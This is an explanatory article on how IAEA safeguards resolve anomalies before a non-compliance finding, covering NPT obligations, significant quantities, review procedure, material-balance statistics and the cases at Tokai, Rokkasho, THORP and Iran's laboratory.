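# How the IAEA resolves safeguards anomalies before a non-compliance finding, and what an AI verification body can learn from it

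## What do IAEA safeguards verify, and who decides?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and verifies, through measures called safeguards, that states do not use that technology to make weapons. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, take samples, and compare the results with what the state has reported. The Secretariat, which is the staff under the Director General, inspects, evaluates and reports. The Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations.

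### What a state promises

Most safeguards work rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), such a state promises under Article II not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III it promises to let the IAEA check that it is complying. Article IV preserves its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which makes verification difficult because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Owning the plant proves little about whether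 a state is keeping its promise, so inspectors have to track the nuclear material.

A second document, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, sets out the details of the checking. Each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes one with the IAEA, and since 1972 these agreements have followed a model text, INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, which reactors produce from thorium.

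Safeguards do not cover ore in a mine, and the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A state may also use nuclear material for a military purpose that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. The normal safeguards on that material then stop for as long as it stays in that use.

Within those limits, the state must submit an initial report on all its nuclear material, describe the design of its facilities, keep records and submit regular accounts. The IAEA checks all this for signs of diversion, which the glossary defines as removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, the IAEA does not have to show that anyone meant to build a weapon if material has left peaceful use and the state cannot say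 why.

### Correct and complete

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is incorrect if it is wrong about something it lists, as when the books show 100 kg in a store that holds 92 kg. It is incomplete if it leaves something out, such as an enrichment hall that the state never mentioned.

Correctness is easier to test than completeness, because inspectors know where to go and what they should find there. To test completeness, they have to search for undeclared material or activities that may not exist, without knowing where to look. But a system that tested only correctness would be easy to cheat, because a state could keep its declared plants in order and build a weapon somewhere else.

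The model agreement covers both declared and undeclared material. It uses the word "all" throughout, and the states that negotiated it rejected a proposal to limit inspection to material a state had reported. But for two decades, inspectors worked facility by facility and did not try to establish whether a country held undeclared material outside its declared sites.

That changed because inspectors uncovered a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. The programme involved nuclear material and activities that Iraq had never declared, even though it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Over the next two years the Board and the member states affirmed that the IAEA had the right and the duty to verify completeness, and the Secretariat then began evaluating each state as a whole instead of plant by plant.

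The reform also produced the Additional Protocol, a legal instrument whose model text (INFCIRC/540) the Board approved in May 1997. States can choose whether to accept it. Those that do give the IAEA information about more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and let inspectors into more places.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, reviewed past non-compliance cases in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). He counted eight states whose cases had reached the Board, and noted that none had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This suggests that the protocol helps, but only weakly, because three of the eight cases (Iraq, Romania and North Korea) arose before the model text existed, and a government with something to hide has an obvious reason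 not to sign.

### How much material matters

Under the model agreement, the objective of safeguards is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded, and sets it at 8 kg for plutonium.

For uranium, the significant quantity depends on enrichment, the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7% in nature. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium (20% or more) and 75 kg below that level, which the IAEA treats as equivalent to 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

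The uranium figures are for the mass of uranium-235, not total uranium. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is the amount in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or about 28 kg enriched to 90%. Seventy-five kilograms is the amount in 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, a typical level for power-reactor fuel. The threshold is higher for less enriched material because a state would have to enrich it further to use it in a weapon.

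The IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. It explains that the figures for a significant quantity allow for the material a weapon-maker would lose in conversion and manufacture. Civil programmes can lawfully hold many significant quantities, sealed and recorded in their accounts.

The Secretariat uses the significant quantity mainly for planning. It works out how much inspection a plant needs for the IAEA to be able to conclude, at the end of an accounting period, that nobody diverted that amount or more. A state must still declare smaller amounts, because the duty to declare covers all material under the agreement, apart from small exemptions that the state can request. A state that fails to declare 2 kg has therefore not met its duty.

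### The yearly conclusions

Each year the Secretariat draws a conclusion for each state with a safeguards agreement in force and reports it to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the Secretariat must first carry out enough safeguards activity in the state and evaluate all the relevant information it holds. It must also address any anomalies, questions and inconsistencies, and judge whether any that remain amount to a safeguards concern.

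For a state with a comprehensive agreement, two conclusions are possible. The weaker one is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The Secretariat can draw it only if it has found no indication that declared material was diverted or that undeclared production or processing took place at the declared sites. This conclusion does not rule out undeclared activities elsewhere in the country.

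The stronger conclusion, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To draw it, the Secretariat must also have found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state. The IAEA can draw it only for states with an Additional Protocol in force, because without the protocol it lacks the information and access to support it. Even a state with a protocol receives the weaker conclusion while the evaluation is under way.

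Both conclusions rest on the absence of indications, so their strength depends on how thorough the search was. The glossary states that absolute assurance is not possible and that the aim is "credible assurances".

The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. By 2024 the number of states with one had reached 75, and the IAEA reported that Morocco was the newcomer that year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board that June, gives the number for 2025 as 75 again. The fuller count for 2025 below comes from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* ("The atomic agency reveals the world's nuclear account"), a report on the IAEA's annual statement by the Arabic-language news site elbalad.news.

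| Agreement in force | Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation still running | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
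| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | None | 11 |

These rows add up to 181, but 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force. The missing state is evidently Iran, which the annual statement treats separately. The IAEA also applies narrower agreements in eight other states. The five nuclear-weapon states volunteer some of their civil facilities for safeguards, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, submit only specified items. The IAEA's conclusions about these eight states cover only those facilities and items.

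The eleven states have no conclusion because the Secretariat has almost nothing to base one on, not because they are under suspicion. They have little or no nuclear material, and long ago they signed the old version of the small quantities protocol, an annex that spares such states most of the routine procedures. According to a 2025 IAEA report to its General Conference, this version suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there.

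A missing conclusion can have very different causes. The European Union noted that the IAEA was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevent inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The IAEA found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern.

For Iran, the Secretariat could not draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. In its statement, the EU attributes the IAEA's inability to verify Iran's high-enriched uranium to a persistent lack of cooperation, and treats it as a compliance matter. The gap in knowledge is similar in both countries, but the other government is helping the inspectors, while Iran, according to the EU, is not.

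### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The Secretariat can do no more on its own than withhold a conclusion. Only the Board can formally find non-compliance, meaning that a state has violated its safeguards agreement.

UNIDIR describes how a case reaches the Board. The Department of Safeguards, the part of the Secretariat that carries out inspections, compares what its inspectors saw with what the state declared. It also draws on satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments. When something does not fit, the state first has a chance to explain. If the matter goes further, safeguards staff usually draft a report with the Secretariat's legal and policy officials, and it goes to the Board as a report of the Director General. The Secretariat may also brief Board members on technical details before they meet.

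The Board then decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. Its members are governments with allies and rivals among the states they judge, so the vote is a political act as well as a judgment of the evidence. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA's Statute directs it to report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly, and to call on the state to correct the problem immediately. Whether the Board must report every violation is disputed. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the IAEA can suspend the state's membership rights.

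Heinonen regards the report to the Security Council as the main means of enforcement, and this seems right. A government willing to hide a nuclear programme will probably not give it up to keep its technical assistance.

The Board can rule only on whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA is not an organ of the NPT and has no authority to rule on whether a state has kept all its promises under the treaty. A finding of non-compliance therefore does not establish that the state was trying to build a bomb, though governments and newspapers often read it that way.

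The Security Council can respond to an IAEA report by imposing sanctions that bind every UN member, which the IAEA cannot do, or it can choose to take no action. In 1992 the new government of Romania disclosed that the former regime had failed to declare the reprocessing of a small amount of plutonium in 1985. The Board asked the Director General to report the case to the Council "for information purposes", and nobody expected penalties against the government that had disclosed it. Iran's case, the subject of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), was also reported to the Council, but in a far more hostile setting.

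## How does the Secretariat follow up an anomaly?

Most problems that inspectors find never reach the Board. If, for example, a state's accounts do not add up, or a satellite image shows a building that is not on the site map, the Secretariat asks the state to explain. The Secretariat has its own terms for these problems and grades them largely by how much they interfere with its yearly conclusion about the state.

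### The classes of signal

The broadest term in the IAEA's glossary is "safeguards implementation issue", which covers anything that needs clarification or follow-up. Some of these issues are mundane. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which explains safeguards methods to the Board, gives the example of nuclear material that inspectors cannot check because no licensed crane operator is available at the plant.

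A *discrepancy* is an inconsistency in the accounts of declared material. The operator's records may contradict each other, disagree with the state's reports to the IAEA, or fail to match what an inspector observed or a camera recorded. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the Secretariat may have to conclude that declared material is unaccountably missing.

The glossary doesn't define *question* or *inconsistency*, although both words appear in the Additional Protocol. Judging by the Secretariat's usage, a question is a gap in its knowledge, such as not knowing what a new building is for. An inconsistency is a conflict between two pieces of information, such as a scientific paper describing research with nuclear material that the state's inventory reports leave out. Neither has to involve declared material, so a question that looks minor can matter more than a discrepancy of a few hundred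 grams in a store that inspectors visit regularly.

An *anomaly* is an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or any other issue that "frustrates or restricts" the IAEA's ability to draw a conclusion. Possible anomalies include refusal of access, tampering with IAEA equipment, unreported changes to a plant's design, and questions or inconsistencies that follow-up fails to resolve. They also include failure to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", which would seem to cover the Ukrainian material that inspectors cannot reach. An anomaly is therefore not always a sign of guilt.

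The glossary's distinction between a discrepancy and an anomaly has changed. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) quotes the 2001 edition, under which a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more was automatically an anomaly. The 2022 edition refers instead to a significant inventory difference found when the IAEA evaluates a plant's material balance, which leaves more to judgement. Heinonen gave Findlay a different working distinction, in which a discrepancy is more than 100 grams of material that nobody has accounted for and "anomaly" refers to the time it takes to resolve one.

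The IAEA gives these definitions no legal status, and none of the terms means non-compliance. Findlay points out that many anomalies are literally breaches, but the Secretariat evidently does not consider the label alone grounds for a report to the Board.

### Who evaluates a state's file

The Department of Safeguards has a State Evaluation Group for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads the group, and its members include specialists in the kind of nuclear industry the state has. The group evaluates all the information the IAEA holds on the state, plans the coming year's inspections and recommends the yearly conclusion.

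Most of the information comes from the state and the IAEA's own inspections and measurements. The rest comes from open sources, such as trade data, and third parties, mainly other governments, which may tell the IAEA about exports they have blocked.

Much of the work is comparing records. If one state reports shipping material abroad, the recipient's accounts should show it arriving. The IAEA sends states a quarterly list of the foreign transfers it cannot match, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams for plutonium). It also compares a state's declarations of joint research with those of the partner country, and checks reported stocks of depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses the metal as shielding.

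Since 2004 the IAEA has used the term "state-level concept" for applying safeguards to each state as a whole, a practice that grew out of the Iraq case. When the Director General reported on it to the Board in September 2013, several governments wanted to know more, and the Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states the following year. Their questions were understandable, because a plan tailored to each state leaves room for favouritism. The Secretariat answered that the concept gave the IAEA no new rights and that all states with the same type of agreement would go through the same process.

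The IAEA has since tried to standardise the tailoring. Under the procedure described in its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), each group maps the routes by which its state could acquire material for a weapon and estimates whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. Short routes, and those that involve plutonium, high-enriched uranium or the plants that make them, receive more inspection.

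By June 2025 the Secretariat had applied this method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other field activities stayed the same or fell. The analysis should also help a group judge how much a signal matters. An undeclared experiment in uranium conversion is more worrying in a country that could soon enrich the product than in one with no enrichment technology.

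### Error or concealment?

The Secretariat looks for its own mistakes before it approaches the state. If an environmental sample does not fit the declared work at a site, staff check for mislabelling, laboratory error, and contamination from elsewhere. For a published article, they consider how reputable the source is, whether the technical content is sound, and whether the subject is relevant to safeguards.

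If the signal remains after these checks, the state has a chance to explain it, and its explanation has to fit information the state does not control. Suppose the building missing from the site map is a workshop that an official forgot to add. The state can send a corrected map and let inspectors in, and they should find an ordinary workshop. If the state is hiding something there, it has to invent a use for the building that agrees with what the IAEA knows from older satellite images, import records, publications and any samples inspectors take. It also has to keep its answers consistent as the IAEA asks further questions.

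A government that is concealing something can pass this test by preparing a consistent story, and an honest one with poor records may fail because it cannot account for work done decades ago. A bad answer therefore justifies more questions but does not by itself establish concealment.

The group could also become attached to its own theory. The IAEA tries to prevent this through structured methods of analysis and several layers of review. The group's own division reviews its report, which then goes to the division's director for clearance and on to a departmental committee that recommends conclusions to the Director General. A separate section checks the report's quality. According to Findlay, the department has occasionally used a "red team", a second group that challenges the first group's conclusion.

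### From the plant to the Board

An inspector who notices a problem at a plant can immediately ask the operator or the state's representative about it. Since the Iraq case, the IAEA has expected inspectors to pursue such problems without automatically consulting headquarters in Vienna. A wrong weight or a missing entry can be resolved at the plant once the operator corrects the record and the inspector is satisfied that it matches the material. The error still goes on record because the IAEA sends the state a statement, usually within 60 days of each inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether they remain open.

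If the problem remains open, the inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, who reports to the division director and to the Deputy Director General who runs the department. A telephone call or an email to the national authority may be enough for a clerical slip, and a corrected report closes the matter. More formal queries go by letter. The state chooses who receives the formal letters on inspection results. Australia has chosen its nuclear regulator, while states with little nuclear material often prefer their foreign ministry. Findlay notes that the state may not reply.

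The Secretariat has two legal bases for asking a state to explain an anomaly. Paragraph 69 of the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to amplify or clarify any of its reports on request, where relevant to safeguards. Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol covers a wider range of questions and inconsistencies. It requires the IAEA to give the state an opportunity to resolve the matter before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. Either way, the IAEA may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity.

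Once the IAEA has established a result under the protocol, it has 30 days to inform the state. That deadline does not limit how long the inquiry can take.

When letters do not settle the matter, the two sides can hold technical meetings. The state may produce original records or correct its past declarations. A corrected declaration is enough only if it accounts for the evidence that prompted the question. To check the correction, the Secretariat may ask for new measurements, samples or complementary access. It can also request a special inspection, which is a stronger power that it rarely uses. The Secretariat has at times called additional access a "visit", hoping to keep the matter technical rather than political. The issue closes when the new results fit the state's account and leave nothing important unexplained.

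If the department cannot resolve the matter, the Deputy Director General takes it to the Director General, who can deal with the government directly. According to Findlay, a serious enough case is likely to go to the Director General even after the department has resolved it. The Director General can still settle the matter without the Board if the government provides the missing explanation or access.

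Otherwise the Director General reports to the Board. The Secretariat decided in 2003 that the report does not have to use the word "non-compliance". The Board can also act without finding non-compliance. If it decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to take it without delay. It can also close a file, as it did in 2015 with the questions about weapons-related work in Iran.

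Few serious cases go through these stages in order. Findlay found that in South Korea and Egypt, revelations about one issue soon led to others. In Iran's case, the exchange of letters over uranium traces began in 2019 and went on for years.

### How often is the explanation innocent?

The Secretariat usually resolves anomalies, as far as anyone outside the IAEA can tell. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report by the US Pacific Northwest Laboratory, assumes that anomalies and discrepancies "normally result from innocent causes". The IAEA told the Board in 2014 that information from third parties had led it to question several states about their declarations, and that in most cases it could complete its assessment and resolve the concern.

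Neither statement includes a percentage. The eight cases that went to the Board do not show how many anomalies the Secretariat closed at earlier stages. The detailed results are in the Safeguards Implementation Report, but only its overall statement of conclusions, some background and a summary are public.

Even a complete count would include any successful deception among the innocent cases, because the Secretariat closes an issue as innocent when it finds the state's explanation satisfactory. It is still very plausible that most signals are innocent, because states submit large numbers of accounting entries and people make mistakes in them. That is less reassuring about the few cases in which a state had a reason to prepare its answer.

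### The dispute over confidentiality

Safeguards agreements oblige the IAEA to protect what it learns, with good reason. Inspectors see commercial secrets, and other governments share intelligence on condition that it stays private. Disclosure could endanger the people who supplied that intelligence. Discretion also makes errors easier to correct, since an official who expects a quiet exchange of letters has less reason to hide a mistake than one who expects a debate in the Board. Findlay quotes David Fischer and Paul Szasz, two earlier writers on safeguards, who described an informal understanding that inspectors or the Director General would screen out trivial deviations unless they seemed part of a scheme to divert material.

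Outsiders cannot check whether the Secretariat treats similar cases the same way, and governments accused of violations have taken advantage of this. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, complained in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009) that Iran had tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the IAEA reported violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt.

Former officials disagree about what happened inside the Secretariat, and outsiders cannot tell who is right because the files are closed. Heinonen told Findlay that suspicions about South Korea existed at least a decade before the IAEA acted on them, but other former safeguards staff dispute this. Former officials also disagree about Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General from 1997 to 2009, whose office took over the final drafting of reports to the Board. In Heinonen's view, ElBaradei's approach gave the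 "guilty party" time to fix a problem before inspectors could look further. Tariq Rauf, who worked under ElBaradei, said that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report, though he did ask the department to justify its recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until the facts were clearer.

Findlay wants the IAEA to publish the Safeguards Implementation Report and to include more detail on each state's performance, while respecting confidentiality. He is right that the IAEA keeps too much secret. The reasons for keeping plant designs and intelligence sources secret hardly apply to statistics. The IAEA could publish how many anomalies of each type it closed, how long each took and on what grounds, without naming any plants. Outsiders could then at least see whether some cases stayed open far longer than others of the same type.

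## How is missing material told apart from measurement error?

In a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, the accounting records almost never match the measurements exactly. Before the Secretariat asks a state to explain the difference, it has to work out whether ordinary measurement error could have caused it.

### The material balance

Operators divide a plant into material balance areas, zones where they can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. From time to time, usually once a year, they measure everything in the area, which is called taking a physical inventory. The IAEA defines the material unaccounted for (MUF) between two inventories as:

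MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books. If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, the books show 250 kg. If the operator then measures 247 kg, MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the operator measured more than the books show.

When material stays in countable items, such as fuel assemblies at a reactor, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other value calls for investigation. This doesn't apply to powders and liquids, which can't be counted. Some of the material, called holdup, sticks in the cracks, corners and pores of the equipment. Some ends up in scrap and waste of mixed composition, which is hard to measure.

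Holdup can be much larger than a plant's operator estimates. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a French plant at Cadarache that made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium. When the plant closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled the powder. By October 2009, workers had recovered 22 kg during the clean-up, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

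Every weighing and laboratory analysis adds some error. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so averaging repeated measurements reduces them. Systematic errors shift every result in the same direction, as when a scale reads slightly high, and repeating the measurement does not reduce them.

### How large a loss has to be

Statisticians combine all these errors into a standard deviation for MUF, written σMUF. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, MUF will fall within two standard deviations of zero about 95% of the time. The IAEA publishes the standard deviations it expects of a well-run plant, as a share of the material in the balance. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel) and 25% for a waste store.

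The test starts from the assumption that nothing is missing, and MUF above a set threshold triggers an alarm. The false-alarm probability is the chance that MUF crosses the threshold when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the chance that it does so when a given amount is missing. Raising the threshold lowers both, so it reduces false alarms but makes real losses more likely to be missed.

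Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contains about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A 1% standard deviation is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there, made this point in a 2009 report that Kuperman and colleagues quote.

For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The total is 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. The same assumptions give the chance of an alarm for smaller losses:

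| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

On this test alone, a state that took enough plutonium for one bomb would be hardly more likely to set off an alarm than one that took nothing. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar result in 1990. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives his figure for Rokkasho as 246 kg. This is slightly below 263 kg, evidently because he used a slightly lower estimate of the plutonium passing through the plant.

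Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms, just as travellers have accepted stricter airport screening since the attacks of September 2001. This would not help much at a plant the size of Rokkasho. If the IAEA accepted a false alarm in one year out of five, it would have only a 23% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. To detect 8 kg with the original probabilities, it would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium, but Johnson did not expect the plant to do better than 0.7%.

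### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

One remedy is to close the material balance more often. About 154 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in an average week, so a 1% measurement error would be about 1.5 kg. The smallest loss that could be reliably detected is 3.29 times that, or about 5 kg, which is less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. This calculation ignores errors in measuring the plant's inventory at the start and end of the week, but Miller also found that weekly inventories could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg.

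A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators use near-real-time accountancy, measuring or estimating the material inside the equipment while the plant is running. This is less accurate than a full inventory. According to Kuperman and colleagues, one such system at Rokkasho had a measurement uncertainty of 6%. Frequent testing also leads to more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm probability would produce two or three a year.

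A thief could also take 8 kg over a year at about 150 grams a week, which no single weekly balance would show. Sequential tests look for a trend or a growing total across the weekly results. Random errors partly cancel out over many weeks, while a steady loss keeps adding up. A systematic error adds up too, so a badly calibrated instrument can produce results much like those of a slow diversion.

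All this assumes that the operator's figures are honest. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a diversion. In "diversion into MUF", the books record the loss truthfully and the state hopes it will pass for measurement error. The state may also enter false amounts for waste or discards to bring MUF closer to zero. In "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors', the books show the material as still present, and inspectors can find the loss only by measuring the containers themselves.

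Inspectors seldom need to measure every container. Suppose a store holds 100 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a state would have to empty at least four. The IAEA's formula for the number of drums to check is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of drums, d is the number the state must have emptied, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. With β at 10%, inspectors have to check 44 drums. To avoid detection, the state might instead take 80 grams from every drum. Inspectors could then discover the theft by checking any one drum, but only if their instruments could reliably detect a 4% shortfall.

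Seals and cameras add a check that does not depend on weighing material. At some reprocessing plants, the IAEA seals tanks of plutonium solution and points cameras at the spent-fuel pool and the route to the cell where machines cut up the fuel. An intact seal shows that nobody opened the tank, even if measurements of its contents are uncertain. Process monitoring also tracks levels and flows inside the plant, which can reveal an unexpected transfer before the next inventory. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for the IAEA to seal or film them all.

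### What critics say remains undetectable

In the 1970s the IAEA's outside advisers on safeguards recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet these targets for one significant quantity at the largest plants, and adopted a looser goal based on what instruments could detect. Lyman reports that the revised criteria of 1991 no longer included the looser goal. He suspects that dropping it may have served to hide how poor the conventional methods were, though others saw the change as an attempt to raise the standard.

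Kuperman and colleagues conclude that accountancy at large plants cannot come close to giving timely warning of the loss of one bomb's worth of material. Their best evidence is a leak at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A pipe to one of the tanks where the operator measured incoming material leaked for months before the leak was discovered in April 2005. It released about 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or roughly 24 significant quantities. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European body that safeguarded the plant, had described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". Yet the operator's safeguards staff saw the first sign of trouble, an abnormal difference between the amounts shipped and received, about eight months after the leak began.

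THORP is not a fair test of the whole system, because seals and cameras are there to catch people removing material, and the solution never left the building. The accountants also noticed the problem before the safety detectors, several of which were broken. But the leak is strong evidence against relying on the material balance alone. The loss was huge and nobody was trying to hide it, yet detection took months when the goal was one month.

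The critics are therefore right about accountancy. The whole system's ability to detect diversion is much harder to quantify, because a state would also have to get past the seals, cameras and inspectors. The system also depends on full cooperation, which a state that meant to divert plutonium would be unlikely to give. The team that designed the Rokkasho safeguards called "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success.

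### The shortfalls at Tokai

Japan cooperated, but three large accounting problems at its Tokai nuclear site still took years to resolve. The figures below appear in both Lyman's 2005 paper and the 2014 paper he co-wrote, so they are not independently confirmed.

The first problem arose at a MOX fuel plant that started up in 1988. Plutonium powder soon began sticking in the gloveboxes. The operator, PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on a way to measure this holdup without taking the gloveboxes apart, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if the measurements attributed all of it to holdup, they could be off by more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

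The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, recover the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the shortfall public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing and replacing old gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the material unaccounted for was below 10 kg. The clean-up showed that most of the missing plutonium had been inside the plant, though the remainder was still more than one significant quantity.

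A second problem was scrap from decades of MOX research and production. Press reports in the mid-1990s said it contained between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium. For the most contaminated scrap, the best available instrument had an error of 10 to 50%, while the international standard was 4%. Even with a 10% error, inspectors measuring 150 kg of plutonium could be 95% sure of detecting a loss only if it was at least about 49 kg. In 1998 PNC agreed to a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it. Lyman could find no public account of its results.

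The largest figure came from Tokai's reprocessing plant, which had opened in 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that over the plant's lifetime, the plutonium measured there had fallen short of the amount estimated to be in the incoming spent fuel by 206 kg, nearly 3% of the total. A few months later it explained most of the gap:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
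| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

These explanations are physically reasonable, because one isotope of plutonium decays into americium and some plutonium always stays in the waste and the cladding. Lyman objects that nobody could know the amounts so precisely, because waste and cladding are hard to measure and the original plutonium content was an estimate.

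He has a point, but the remaining 59 kg is not especially suspicious. If 206 kg was nearly 3% of the total, the plant had handled roughly 7,000 kg, and a 1% systematic error over its lifetime would come to about 70 kg. The original 206 kg is hard to explain as measurement error on that basis, so Japan's explanation depends heavily on the waste figure. The IAEA has never accused Japan of trying to divert plutonium. But the fuel plant's shortfall was better explained than the reprocessing plant's, because PNC physically recovered most of the missing material.

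### The uranium from Iran's laboratory

In Iran, the quantities were much smaller and the state was much less trusted. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran converted natural uranium and made uranium metal in undeclared experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratory (JHL). It declared the leftover material in 2003 and 2004.

In 2011, inspectors checked the uranium metal and waste at the laboratory. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA's measurements differed from the operator's figures by 19.8 kg. By August 2012, the IAEA had reduced the discrepancy after further analysis and clarifications from Iran, but it had not fully resolved it by early 2013.

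Iran later moved solid waste and metal from JHL to its Uranium Conversion Facility and dissolved them. This should have made the uranium easier to measure, since a well-mixed solution is more uniform than drums of scrap. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a February report to the Board, inspectors verified in March 2022 the dissolution of what Iran had declared as 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but the amount they measured did not match the declaration. The report does not give the size of the difference.

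In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounting reports stating that the waste from JHL had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA accepted the correction and considered the discrepancy at the conversion plant "rectified". But the correction created a discrepancy at the laboratory. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experiments had used 100 kg of uranium and Iran had declared 60 kg left as metal and 40 kg as waste. If the waste held only 30 kg, correcting that entry resolves the discrepancy at the conversion plant but leaves 10 kg from the experiments unaccounted for.

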